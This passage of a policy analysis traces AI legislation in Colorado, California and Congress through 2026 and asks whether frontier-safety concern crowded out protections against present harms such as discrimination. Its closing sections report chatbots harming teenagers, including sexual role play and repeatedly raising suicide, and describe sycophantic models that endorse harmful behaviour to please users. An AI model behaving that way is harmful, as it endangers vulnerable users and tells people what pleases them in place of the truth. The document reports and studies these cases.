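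The bill took four weeks to pass, from April 10 to May 8, 2024. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, National Law Review reported. Polis, the attorney general and the bill's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, then signed a letter promising to revise it, citing the technology industry's concerns. Businesses had told them the law went too far and would hurt innovation and jobs, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026). Consumer advocates thought it was too weak.

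Talks failed in the 2025 regular session. In a special session that August, Rodriguez proposed a rewrite that included new liability for AI companies. According to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*, industry leaders warned that AI development would leave the state. Facing likely defeat, Rodriguez replaced the rewrite with a delay of the law's implementation from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

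Polis then convened a working group of technology, business, labor and legal leaders, whose framework became SB 26-189. The replacement passed in less than two weeks, by 57–6 in the House and 34–1 in the Senate, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Polis signed it on May 14.

The new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. It also omits the bias audits that the first law required. Rodriguez called it "more of a notice bill" in KUNC's *Colorado’s AI compromise would drop requirement* (2026). Developers must still tell deployers about a system's intended uses, risks and limitations, and deployers must keep records for at least three years. People still get notice, and they can correct inaccurate data and ask for human review. The attorney general still enforces the law, but until 2030 companies can usually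 fix a violation before they face penalties.

Suppose a landlord's screening software gives Black applicants lower scores for no good reason. The first law would have given the landlord strong reasons to test for this before anyone complained. Under the second, a rejected applicant learns what part the software played and can ask a person to reconsider. But each applicant sees only their own rejection, and a pattern like the one in Earnest's loans appears only when someone compares many applicants. The new law no longer requires the landlord to make that comparison.

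Even so, much of the coalition that had wanted a stronger law supported the replacement. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) records that the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition testified in favor, alongside the Colorado Technology Association. Consumer Reports, Data & Society and a local of the Communications Workers of America asked for amendments. Nobody who testified at the hearing opposed the bill outright. Labor and consumer groups said it offered a way to hold developers accountable for discrimination, and they may also have doubted that the first law would take effect.

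The dispute has since moved to the attorney general's rules. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of businesses' obligations. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organizations want stronger rules. As of late November, the law was still due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

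Frontier safety hardly figures in the dispute over Colorado's law. The Colorado Sun's account of the two-year fight mentions technology companies, the governor, unions and consumer groups, but no competing frontier-safety bill. The nearest connection is Elon Musk, who publicly supported California's frontier-safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and whose company xAI sued in April 2026 to block Colorado's law. Critics who suspect executives of favoring distant dangers over present ones could reasonably cite both decisions. But xAI's lawyers argued that the law was vague and invited arbitrary enforcement, and by then Colorado's leaders had been promising to weaken it for almost two years.

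### The bill that California kept postponing

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has tried since 2023 to give Californians similar rights. Her first bill stalled that year, before Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. Her second, AB 2930, passed the Assembly in 2024, but senators narrowed it to employment decisions and she shelved it at the end of August. Her third, AB 1018, would have required notice of automated decisions, a way to correct mistakes and appeal, and tests for bias. It passed the Assembly 50–16 in June 2025 and cleared two Senate committees, but Bauer-Kahan postponed it in the session's last hours.

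CalMatters (2025) reported that she wanted more time to talk to Governor Gavin Newsom and to the bill's more than 70 opponents. The opponents included technology companies, venture capital firms, hospitals, the health-care company Kaiser Permanente, and the policymaking body for California's courts. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, a sponsor of the bill, said she had seen more lobbyists trying to kill it that week than she had ever seen for any other AI bill.

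Bauer-Kahan revived AB 1018 in August 2026 after accepting large cuts. The bill no longer required detailed impact assessments or outside audits, and several duties applied only when a decision went against someone, according to the Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026). The council called the changes meaningful improvements but still opposed the bill because companies would face new state rules and possible lawsuits. AB 1018 then missed the Senate's deadline and died, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

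SB 7, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney that dealt only with work, would have made employers disclose an automated system 30 days before using it and let workers ask each year for the data behind discipline or firing. McNerney had already removed from the bill a right to appeal and a ban on predicting workers' political beliefs or emotional state. Newsom vetoed it anyway in October 2025. He objected that its notice rules would cover even innocuous tools, and he wanted to see how the privacy regulators' new rules worked first.

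In March 2025, Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed HB 2094, which resembled Colorado's first law. He argued that the bill would burden businesses and discourage investment. The legislature sent him no frontier-safety bill that session.

### Lofgren's objection to SB 1047

SB 1047 applied to the largest and most expensive AI models. It would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held developers liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

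On August 7, 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, asked Wiener to set the bill aside. In her letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she wrote that it was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring demonstrable risks such as misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental impacts and workforce displacement. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models led to mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation.

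This applies the distraction critique to a specific bill, but it takes up one paragraph of a three-page letter. Lofgren also argued that the tests the bill relied on did not yet exist, that liability would discourage developers from releasing models for others to build on, and that companies might leave California. She supported the bill's whistleblower protections and its plan for CalCompute, a public computing resource. She did not suggest adding anything on discrimination.

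Lofgren's point about evidence was reasonable in 2024, when no standard test could show whether a model could cause a disaster. It is weaker as a complaint about priorities, because a bill can leave out discrimination without setting back work on it. To show that SB 1047 harmed that work, Lofgren would have needed to argue that it was taking time or support that AB 2930, then before the same Senate, could have used, but she did not mention AB 2930.

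Groups that work on present harms also supported the bill, which doesn't fit a contest between present and future harms. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which worries chiefly about catastrophe; Encode Justice, a youth organization that began as a campaign against using algorithms to help decide whom to jail before trial; and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic inequality. Other supporters included the unions SEIU California and SAG-AFTRA; the National Organization for Women; Fund Her, which helps women run for office; and the Latino Community Foundation. SEIU California, which represents home-care workers and public employees, evidently saw no need to choose between the two concerns, since it later sponsored AB 1018, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Automated decision systems* (2025).

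### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom made part of this objection in his message of September 29, 2024 (Newsom 2024). He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. He complained that SB 1047 applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He also objected that it did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

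But Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major disaster before acting, and he said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He did not dismiss catastrophe as a distraction. He mainly demanded rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and where people use them.

A law covering high-risk settings and critical decisions would have closely resembled AB 2930, which had failed a month earlier. When legislators sent Newsom a roughly similar workplace bill the following year, he vetoed it as too broad. His argument for regulating uses instead of models was therefore a poor predictor of which bills he would sign in 2025.

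### When business groups make the same argument

Two days after Lofgren wrote to Wiener, CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby, publicized her objection in its newsletter. The chamber was campaigning against SB 1047, but it also opposed AB 2930 and AB 1018, which dealt with the discrimination that Lofgren said SB 1047 left out. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that SB 1047 would hinder innovation and investment, and a year later it opposed AB 1018, partly because of costs outside California.

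If SB 1047 really had taken drafting time from AB 2930, the chamber's motives for repeating the argument would be irrelevant. But the critique is also a recommendation about what legislators should do instead, so it matters who is making it. Someone who opposes a catastrophe bill because discrimination deserves the time should want the time spent on discrimination. The chamber's position would have left California with neither law. Lofgren has some claim to consistency, since she had co-written a federal privacy bill that would let people request human review of automated decisions. After the veto, she said in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that Congress should handle AI risk.

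The critique can help civil-rights groups defeat a frontier-safety bill, but it doesn't win them votes from allies who stop supporting them when the subject turns to hiring software. Defeating SB 1047 did not visibly help AB 1018 or SB 7 in 2025. That is only a rough test, because Wiener introduced SB 53 the same year, which kept frontier safety on the legislature's agenda.

### Did anyone change sides?

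One entry in California's records looks like displacement. On September 13, 2025, the Senate moved AB 1018 to its inactive file "at the request of Senator Wiener", according to FastDemocracy, just as the legislature was finishing work on his SB 53.

The more likely explanation is procedural. An Assembly member needs a senator to handle a bill on the Senate floor, and Bauer-Kahan had already announced the pause herself. Wiener had also voted for AB 1018 in the judiciary committee that July. A private bargain is possible, but the votes show no sign of one.

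Other sponsors stayed with their bills or worked on both agendas. Rodriguez carried every major version of Colorado's law. *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* (Webster, 2026) mentions McNerney, who wrote SB 7, in its coverage of proposals for independent assessments of AI systems and models. Working on those proposals could have left him less time for workers, but California's workplace legislation advanced that year. The CalMatters and Colorado Sun accounts of how AB 1018 and SB 24-205 ran into trouble mention no aide or vote that moved to a frontier-safety bill.

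The best evidence for the critics is a remark by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who audits algorithms for discrimination. When Bauer-Kahan postponed AB 1018, Raji told CalMatters it was "disappointing" that the bill wasn't a priority for people in AI policy. Her remark suggests that some experts and advocates had put their effort elsewhere, a kind of displacement that would not show up in voting records. But Raji did not say they had gone to work on catastrophic risks. She saw the delay as a sign of the same corporate influence she had encountered while helping with a state report on generative AI.

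### Other explanations

The number of organizations a bill would regulate explains much of why some bills passed and others failed. A frontier-safety law applies to a handful of developers, while AB 1018 would have reached employers, landlords, banks, hospitals, courts and public agencies, each with its own lobbyists and reasons to object. Colorado's replacement law applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits, whereas California's privacy rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds. Breadth doesn't explain every outcome, since SB 1047 would have regulated very few companies and still failed, while the worker-protection law SB 947 covers employers across California and passed.

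Compliance cost is harder to judge because the estimates are uncertain. California's courts put the cost of AB 1018 to the state at up to $300 million a year, and legislative staff thought public bodies might spend hundreds of millions. Yet the state technology department reported that no state agency used high-risk automated systems. Courts and local agencies may account for some of the gap. In Colorado, the U.S. Chamber complained in October 2026 that the attorney general's office had published no numerical estimate of its rules' cost. Businesses may be right that the costs are high, but legislators weakened these bills without a reliable figure.

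Cost also doesn't explain why the Orange County Business Council still opposed AB 1018 after the expensive assessments and audits were removed. It objected to the remaining liability and to a patchwork of state rules. Liability was a central issue for SB 1047 too, and companies found its replacement, SB 53, easier to accept. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, found that technology lobbying had weakened SB 53 and that legislators had traded away safety and liability provisions.

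Both agendas made progress through less demanding measures that followed more demanding ones. SB 53 followed the defeat of SB 1047, Colorado's notice bill replaced a duty to prevent discrimination, and SB 947 asks less of employers than SB 7 did. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on it primarily, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer must notify the worker when announcing the decision. SB 7 would have required notice a month before the employer began using the system. Industry resistance to expensive duties and lawsuits fits these cases better than competition between the two agendas. AB 1018 is the exception to the pattern, since it failed even after losing many of its heaviest duties.

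Federal pressure mattered mainly in Colorado, and only late in the process. The Justice Department (2026) joined xAI's suit on April 24, a week before Rodriguez introduced the replacement bill. The department argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by imposing a duty to prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting systems meant to increase diversity. The replacement contains neither provision, and Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) noted the omission of the challenged diversity clause. The lawsuit may have affected those details and made a quick compromise more attractive, but it can't explain the governor's reservations in 2024 or the delay in 2025.

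Organized labor had more success in California in 2026. Union leaders told Newsom that his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). He signed seven, several of them on September 30, in a month of many warnings about human extinction. That same day, he signed a bill requiring gene synthesis companies to screen customers and their orders, a standard proposal for preventing engineered pandemics (Governor of California, 2026, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*). He also approved a requirement that developers of clinical decision tools take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias.

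September 2026 was one of the best months California's unions have had, which is evidence against the claim that attention to catastrophe reliably pushes out work on present harms. Unions could offer Newsom help in a presidential primary, and they used that leverage for bills that had reached his desk. This did not help the wider protections for tenants, borrowers and students in AB 1018, which had died in the Senate a month earlier.

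## Was protection from state laws traded for frontier-safety rules?

Congress could override most state AI laws with a single clause, including the ones California's unions won in September 2026. If it paired that clause with national rules for frontier models, the groups most worried about catastrophe would get rules they wanted, while tenants, workers and parents could lose state protections. Frontier-safety groups would have to decide whether to accept that bargain. This would be a practical test of the distraction critique because anyone could read the bargain's terms, whereas it is hard to find out whether fear of catastrophe took time away from drafting a lending bill.

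### The ten-year moratorium

The first proposal made that decision easy because it offered them nothing. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. That threatened both Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination and the frontier-safety bills then before the California and New York legislatures.

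In a May 20 letter to a House subcommittee, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights called the proposed moratorium on state AI laws a "10-year get out of jail free card" for companies (*Center for Civil Rights and Technology Letter Opposing 10-year State AI Moratorium*, 2025). Its examples were all present harms, such as software that denies someone life-saving care and scams aimed at older people. The coalition objected to overriding state laws when Congress had enacted no safeguards of its own, and it asked for federal rules on bias assessments, notice, redress, privacy and audits. It left open whether it would accept preemption in exchange for a strong federal law on those subjects.

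More than a hundred organizations, including the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Alphabet Workers Union, signed another letter that month. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, also fought the moratorium, as did Encode, the youth organization that had co-sponsored SB 1047, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports frontier-safety laws. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in the New York Times that a ten-year ban was far too blunt. But he suggested that a federal transparency standard could eventually replace state laws, which is close to the exchange two members of Congress proposed a year later.

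Forty state attorneys general from both parties, more than 260 state legislators and seventeen Republican governors also objected to the moratorium. It would have taken power from their own offices, so they had reason to oppose it whatever they thought of AI.

In the Senate, Republicans Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn tried to save the moratorium by cutting it to five years and adding exceptions for child safety and for performers' voices and likenesses. Blackburn abandoned the compromise a day later, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they knew they had lost. The alliance between the two camps is also weaker evidence than it looks, because frontier-safety groups would have lost their own state laws and gotten no federal rule in return, so self-interest alone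 would have led them to oppose the moratorium.

### The defense bill and the executive order

Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were circulating new language to block enforcement of state AI laws. House leaders hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, but they gave up in early December and the final bill left it out.

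Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. It also directed White House advisers to propose a federal law that would preempt state laws that conflict with the administration's policy.

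Trump exempted three subjects from that proposal: child safety, data centers and other computing infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. He did not exempt civil rights or work, and the order cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example of a harmful state law. Child-safety groups had won a concession that civil-rights groups and frontier-safety groups had not. But the exemptions covered only the proposed legislation and didn't stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

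An executive order can't repeal a state law. In the Daily Journal's *California pushes back as Congress tries to preempt state AI law*, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, described three routes to preemption: Congress can override the states directly, Congress can give an agency the power to do so, or the executive can attach conditions to federal money. Arnold said Congress had not acted and the agencies in question lacked the power. EPIC, the privacy group that wants stronger rules in Colorado, takes a similar view and has contested every federal preemption move since that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

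The administration therefore needed legislation. In March 2026 it released a framework for a federal bill, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. But Republicans lacked the sixty Senate votes to pass one without Democrats, who would want something in return.

### What the June 2026 draft offered

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) reports that Trahan attributed her decision to the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April. Her explanation is some of the best evidence critics have, because it shows that concern about a dangerous model helped persuade a Democrat to accept preemption. It fits the argument about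 dated predictions less well, since Trahan was responding to something a model could already do.

On June 4, they and two more members of each party released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft (a text that members publish for comment before introducing a bill). Its main safety duties would apply to large frontier developers, defined as companies that had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They would also have to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model, to the Commerce Department within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

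The draft defined catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Biased lending would fall outside that definition.

Each large developer would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year of the law's enactment, and every six months after that, to check whether it was following its plan and whether the plan was good enough. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could enforce the rules alongside the federal government. But a company that hired its auditor and handed over its records might not have to act on the auditor's findings, Bullock notes. The auditors would also be immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, according to the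 *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

The licensing agency would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for the center, whose current budget is $15 million. Civil-society groups asked the institute in 2024 not to neglect more ordinary software, but the draft's auditors would look only at catastrophic risk.

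The draft did somewhat more for workers. When AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, the employer's 60-day notice would have to describe the AI, estimate its share of the job losses, and list any retraining the employer had offered. The draft would also require forecasts for at least fifteen occupations sensitive to AI and a study of aid for displaced workers. But its summary lists no limits on workplace surveillance or automated discipline, and no duty to test hiring or lending software for bias.

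### Which state laws it would have overridden

In exchange, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model for three years. The draft exempted laws on how people use or deploy AI, general laws, and common-law claims such as product liability suits. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists civil-rights, workplace, copyright and consumer-privacy laws among the general laws that would survive. If the sponsors were right, Massachusetts could still have brought its lending case against Earnest, and California could still have required human oversight when an employer used AI to fire someone.

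Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which means replacing them with a similar national rule. It said the draft would "preempt" California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of the state's watermarking law. Roll Call points out that the draft's text does not distinguish between the two, but the practical difference matters to the argument about a trade. Frontier-safety groups would lose state laws but get a federal version with more money and more expert staff behind it. People who wanted to know what data had gone into a smaller company's model would lose the California law and get nothing in return, and federal watermarking standards would be voluntary.

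Trahan's office gave up the training-data law because it applies to startups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies. The concern about the burden on small firms is fair, but exempting them and keeping the rule for everyone else could also have addressed it.

It is harder to tell which state laws the words "specifically regulating" would cover. Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI safety, writes that no existing preemption law uses the phrase, and he expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, which involved a federal law that barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operated. The Supreme Court held that this law also overrode a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs, because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid preemption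 by rewriting a rule on training a model as a rule on selling one.

The draft also defined development to include choosing training objectives, fine-tuning a model, and evaluating it before release. Bullock concludes that the draft would almost certainly override parts of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions, and Colorado's replacement for its discrimination law. He is less sure about state laws on chatbots for children. Those laws regulate the company that offers the chatbot, but the company might have to change how it trains the model in order to comply.

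Bullock may be too pessimistic about Colorado. Most of Colorado's new law governs the landlords, employers and lenders that use AI, and the draft would have left laws on use in place. But it might have overridden the developer's duty to tell those organizations about a system's risks and limitations. A developer might argue that it could meet this duty only by testing the system before release, which the draft counted as development. If a court agreed, landlords might learn less about the software's flaws. The Future of Privacy Forum concluded more cautiously that the draft would mainly affect frontier-safety laws and create uncertainty for laws that mix development with deployment.

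On either reading, the draft is far narrower than the 2025 moratorium. But it would also have stopped states from passing new laws on model development for three years, which Bullock considers a greater loss than losing any existing law.

### Who refused the bargain

The House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft within hours, saying it "does not meet the enormity" of the moment, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists labor unions and consumer advocates among the other opponents. Both had good reason to object, since the layoff notices would tell workers why they had lost their jobs without helping them keep them, and the draft gave consumers no new federal right to challenge an automated decision. Parts of the industry also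 opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

The more telling opposition came from groups that had wanted federal rules on catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation was already running advertisements in Massachusetts before the release, urging Trahan not to accept a ban on state AI laws. Its president, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake". He said that the draft would turn existing state laws from a minimum into a federal maximum, and that states had protected families while Congress stalled.

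Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* (2026) said the draft would "freeze state laws protecting kids, workers, and consumers". That exaggerated the effect on most existing workplace laws, because they regulate employers' use of AI. Carson's point about future laws is stronger. If state legislators had discovered in 2027 that they could prevent some new harm only by regulating how companies train models, they would have had to wait for Congress to act or for the three years to end.

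Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed it. He argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection. These objections suggest that he cared about more than catastrophic risk.

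These groups also had selfish reasons to refuse. State legislatures had passed three frontier-safety laws in a year, while Congress had passed none. Bullock worried that the draft would lock in the standards of 2026 just as more capable models made stricter ones necessary. He also thought it politically foolish to override child-safety laws, which have powerful supporters, in return for a bill with no child-safety provisions. A safety group could have refused out of concern for children, because it wanted tougher frontier laws in California and New York, or because it needed allies. Their public statements don't show which motive mattered most.

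In a joint article that DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes, the sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, argued that a policy for such a powerful technology would last only if both parties wrote it. Trahan's office added that state enforcement would keep the federal government from becoming "a single point of failure", and that the three-year limit would force Congress to revisit the subject.

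Bullock opposed the draft as written, but he argued that its federal rules could fix weaknesses in state laws. California's law lets a company comply by publishing a vague safety plan, and he gave xAI as an example. Illinois requires audits but has no system for licensing auditors, and because companies pay them, auditors may compete to be the least demanding. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for both safety plans and auditors. Bullock therefore called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, even though he thought its preemption clause made it worse than no law.

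### The narrower bill

On July 23 the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which turned the frontier-safety part of the draft into a separate bill. The preemption clause changed the most from the draft. Representative Scott Peters, one of the Democrats, credited researchers, experts and civil-society advocates with improving the bill, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

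| | Moratorium (House version, May 2025) | Discussion draft (June 2026) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
| Duration | Ten years | Three years | No end date |
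| New federal safety rules | None | Safety plans, incident reports, licensed auditors | The same, plus emergency orders to halt a dangerous model |
| Who must hire a licensed auditor | Nobody | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
| Specific exception for laws protecting minors | No | No | Yes |

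The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also let states regulate AI use through civil-rights, consumer-protection and privacy law. California's training-data law would probably survive because it doesn't concern catastrophic risk, and Colorado's notice law would probably survive too. Large developers below the top tier would need a yearly independent audit, but the auditor wouldn't need a license.

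It is still unclear which state rules the bill would block. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers, and a company and a state could disagree about whether an existing duty counts as new. Trahan's office has said that the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. The part on incident reports also covers more than catastrophes, since it applies to any "material failure of a safety mitigation". If a state required developers to report cases in which a chatbot's safeguards failed and an adult user was harmed, a developer could argue that federal law overrode the requirement. A rule limited to children would be less open to that challenge.

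The narrower bill also left out the draft's layoff notices and whistleblower protections, neither of which is listed in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Critics could fairly point out that the sponsors moved ahead with the frontier rules without the main provision for workers. The reason may have been practical, because a bill about layoffs would go to a different committee. The sponsors could still introduce the rest separately, but workers would have to wait for that second bill.

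### Did the safety camp refuse a trade?

The fear of a trade was reasonable, because two members of Congress, Obernolte and Trahan, proposed one in writing. Their proposal offered a federal replacement for most of what frontier-safety groups would lose, and much less for anyone else. But the critique also predicts that people worried about catastrophe will treat other people's protections as expendable, and two prominent safety groups publicly rejected this offer, both citing consumers and children among their reasons.

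They refused that particular bargain but might accept another. Bullock expected that most of the AI safety community, and perhaps child-safety advocates too, would support or at least tolerate a federal law that clearly replaced only the state frontier-safety laws. The FRONTIER Act came close to that. Such a law would take little from tenants or workers directly, but they could lose allies. Once frontier developers answered to a national standard, safety groups would have less at stake in a later fight over state laws on hiring or lending. Choosing whether to join that fight would test their commitment better than the 2025 vote did, but no group has had to make that choice yet.

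It is also unclear how much their refusal mattered. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers expected the draft to fail because of opposition from industry and members of Congress, including House Democratic leaders. The change from June to July is better evidence of influence, since the sponsors removed much of what safety and child-safety advocates had objected to. Peters also thanked civil-society advocates, which supports that reading, though he named no one.

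By December 2026, none of these proposals had become law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Any bill still pending will lapse when this Congress ends in early January.

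Democrats' gains in the November elections have changed the likely terms of such a trade. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the incoming members to want heavier regulation but notes that their bills would have to survive a veto by Trump. A president who wants preemption would need Congress to pass it, and a Congress that wants safety rules would need him to accept them, so another offer like the one in June is likely.

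## How did child safety bring the two camps together?

When child-safety and frontier-safety groups fought the 2025 moratorium together, both were mainly defending state laws. Chatbots gave them something to propose. A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product used or designed for an ongoing personal or emotional relationship. By September 2025, several families were suing chatbot developers over a child's suicide or self-harm. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported growing common ground between children's online safety advocates and people who work on AI safety.

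### A present harm with its cause in the model

These cases provided the kind of evidence that critics of catastrophe talk had been demanding since 2023. The harm had already happened, and some of the conversations were still on the children's phones. The victims were identifiable, and their families were willing to speak for them. A parent can read a chatbot's messages aloud to a Senate committee, while a rejected job applicant rarely learns how software scored the application.

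Frontier-safety groups could recognize the cause, because it lay partly in how developers train models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a chatbot bill, describes sycophancy, a model's tendency to reinforce whatever its user believes or wants. When developers use human feedback to make a model more helpful, they can also teach it to please people instead of telling them the truth. The committee cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than human answers did. People who fear loss of control over AI worry that training more capable systems could likewise produce behavior the developer did not want.

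The families' lawyers would dispute the word "failure", since they argue that companies deliberately built chatbots to keep children talking. Either way, only the developer can fix the model, because parents can't retrain a chatbot the way a lender like Earnest can drop a biased variable. That is a reason to require testing before release and to hold developers liable, which frontier-safety groups already wanted for other reasons. The tests themselves would differ, since checking how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager doesn't show whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

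### The parents' testimony

On September 16, 2025, three parents testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. Megan Garcia testified that her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14 after chatbots on Character.AI had drawn him into sexual role play (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). She said the platform had no way to alert an adult when he wrote about suicide.

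Matthew Raine's son Adam, who died at 16, had first used ChatGPT for homework. Raine said that over six months ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. He also accused OpenAI of squeezing months of safety testing into a week to release the model before its competitors. Frontier-safety groups also complain that competition leads laboratories to rush safety testing, though they usually worry about much larger disasters.

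A mother who testified as Jane Doe said that her son had survived but was living in a treatment center. She said Character.AI had forced her claim into private arbitration and argued that a contract her son supposedly accepted at 15 limited its liability to $100. These were the families' accounts, from disputed lawsuits. Nobody from the companies testified, though Hawley said he had asked Mark Zuckerberg to come or send someone.

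Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group, described tests it ran with Stanford Medicine using accounts set up as teenagers. Even when a message referred plainly to suicide, only about one conversation in five with Meta's chatbot led to appropriate help. Torney asked Congress for age checks, limits on companion chatbots for minors, developer liability, mandatory safety testing and public reporting of failures. He also wanted states to keep the right to set their own AI policies. Doe asked for outside certification before release. Apart from the age limits, a frontier-safety group could have made most of the same requests. None of the five witnesses mentioned AGI or extinction in their opening statements, so the case they gave senators for testing AI products did not depend on forecasts of either.

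Senator Richard Blumenthal compared the chatbots to cars with defective brakes, whose makers blamed parents for bad driving. He and Hawley had already written a broad framework for regulating AI, but he told the families that their cases demanded "action on its own". Blumenthal had thought superhuman AI might be only years away, yet he was proposing to address a present harm ahead of his larger plan. One exchange can't settle whether AGI warnings draw attention away from present harms, but it is evidence against the idea that senators who take AGI seriously lose interest in current victims.

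### California's first two bills

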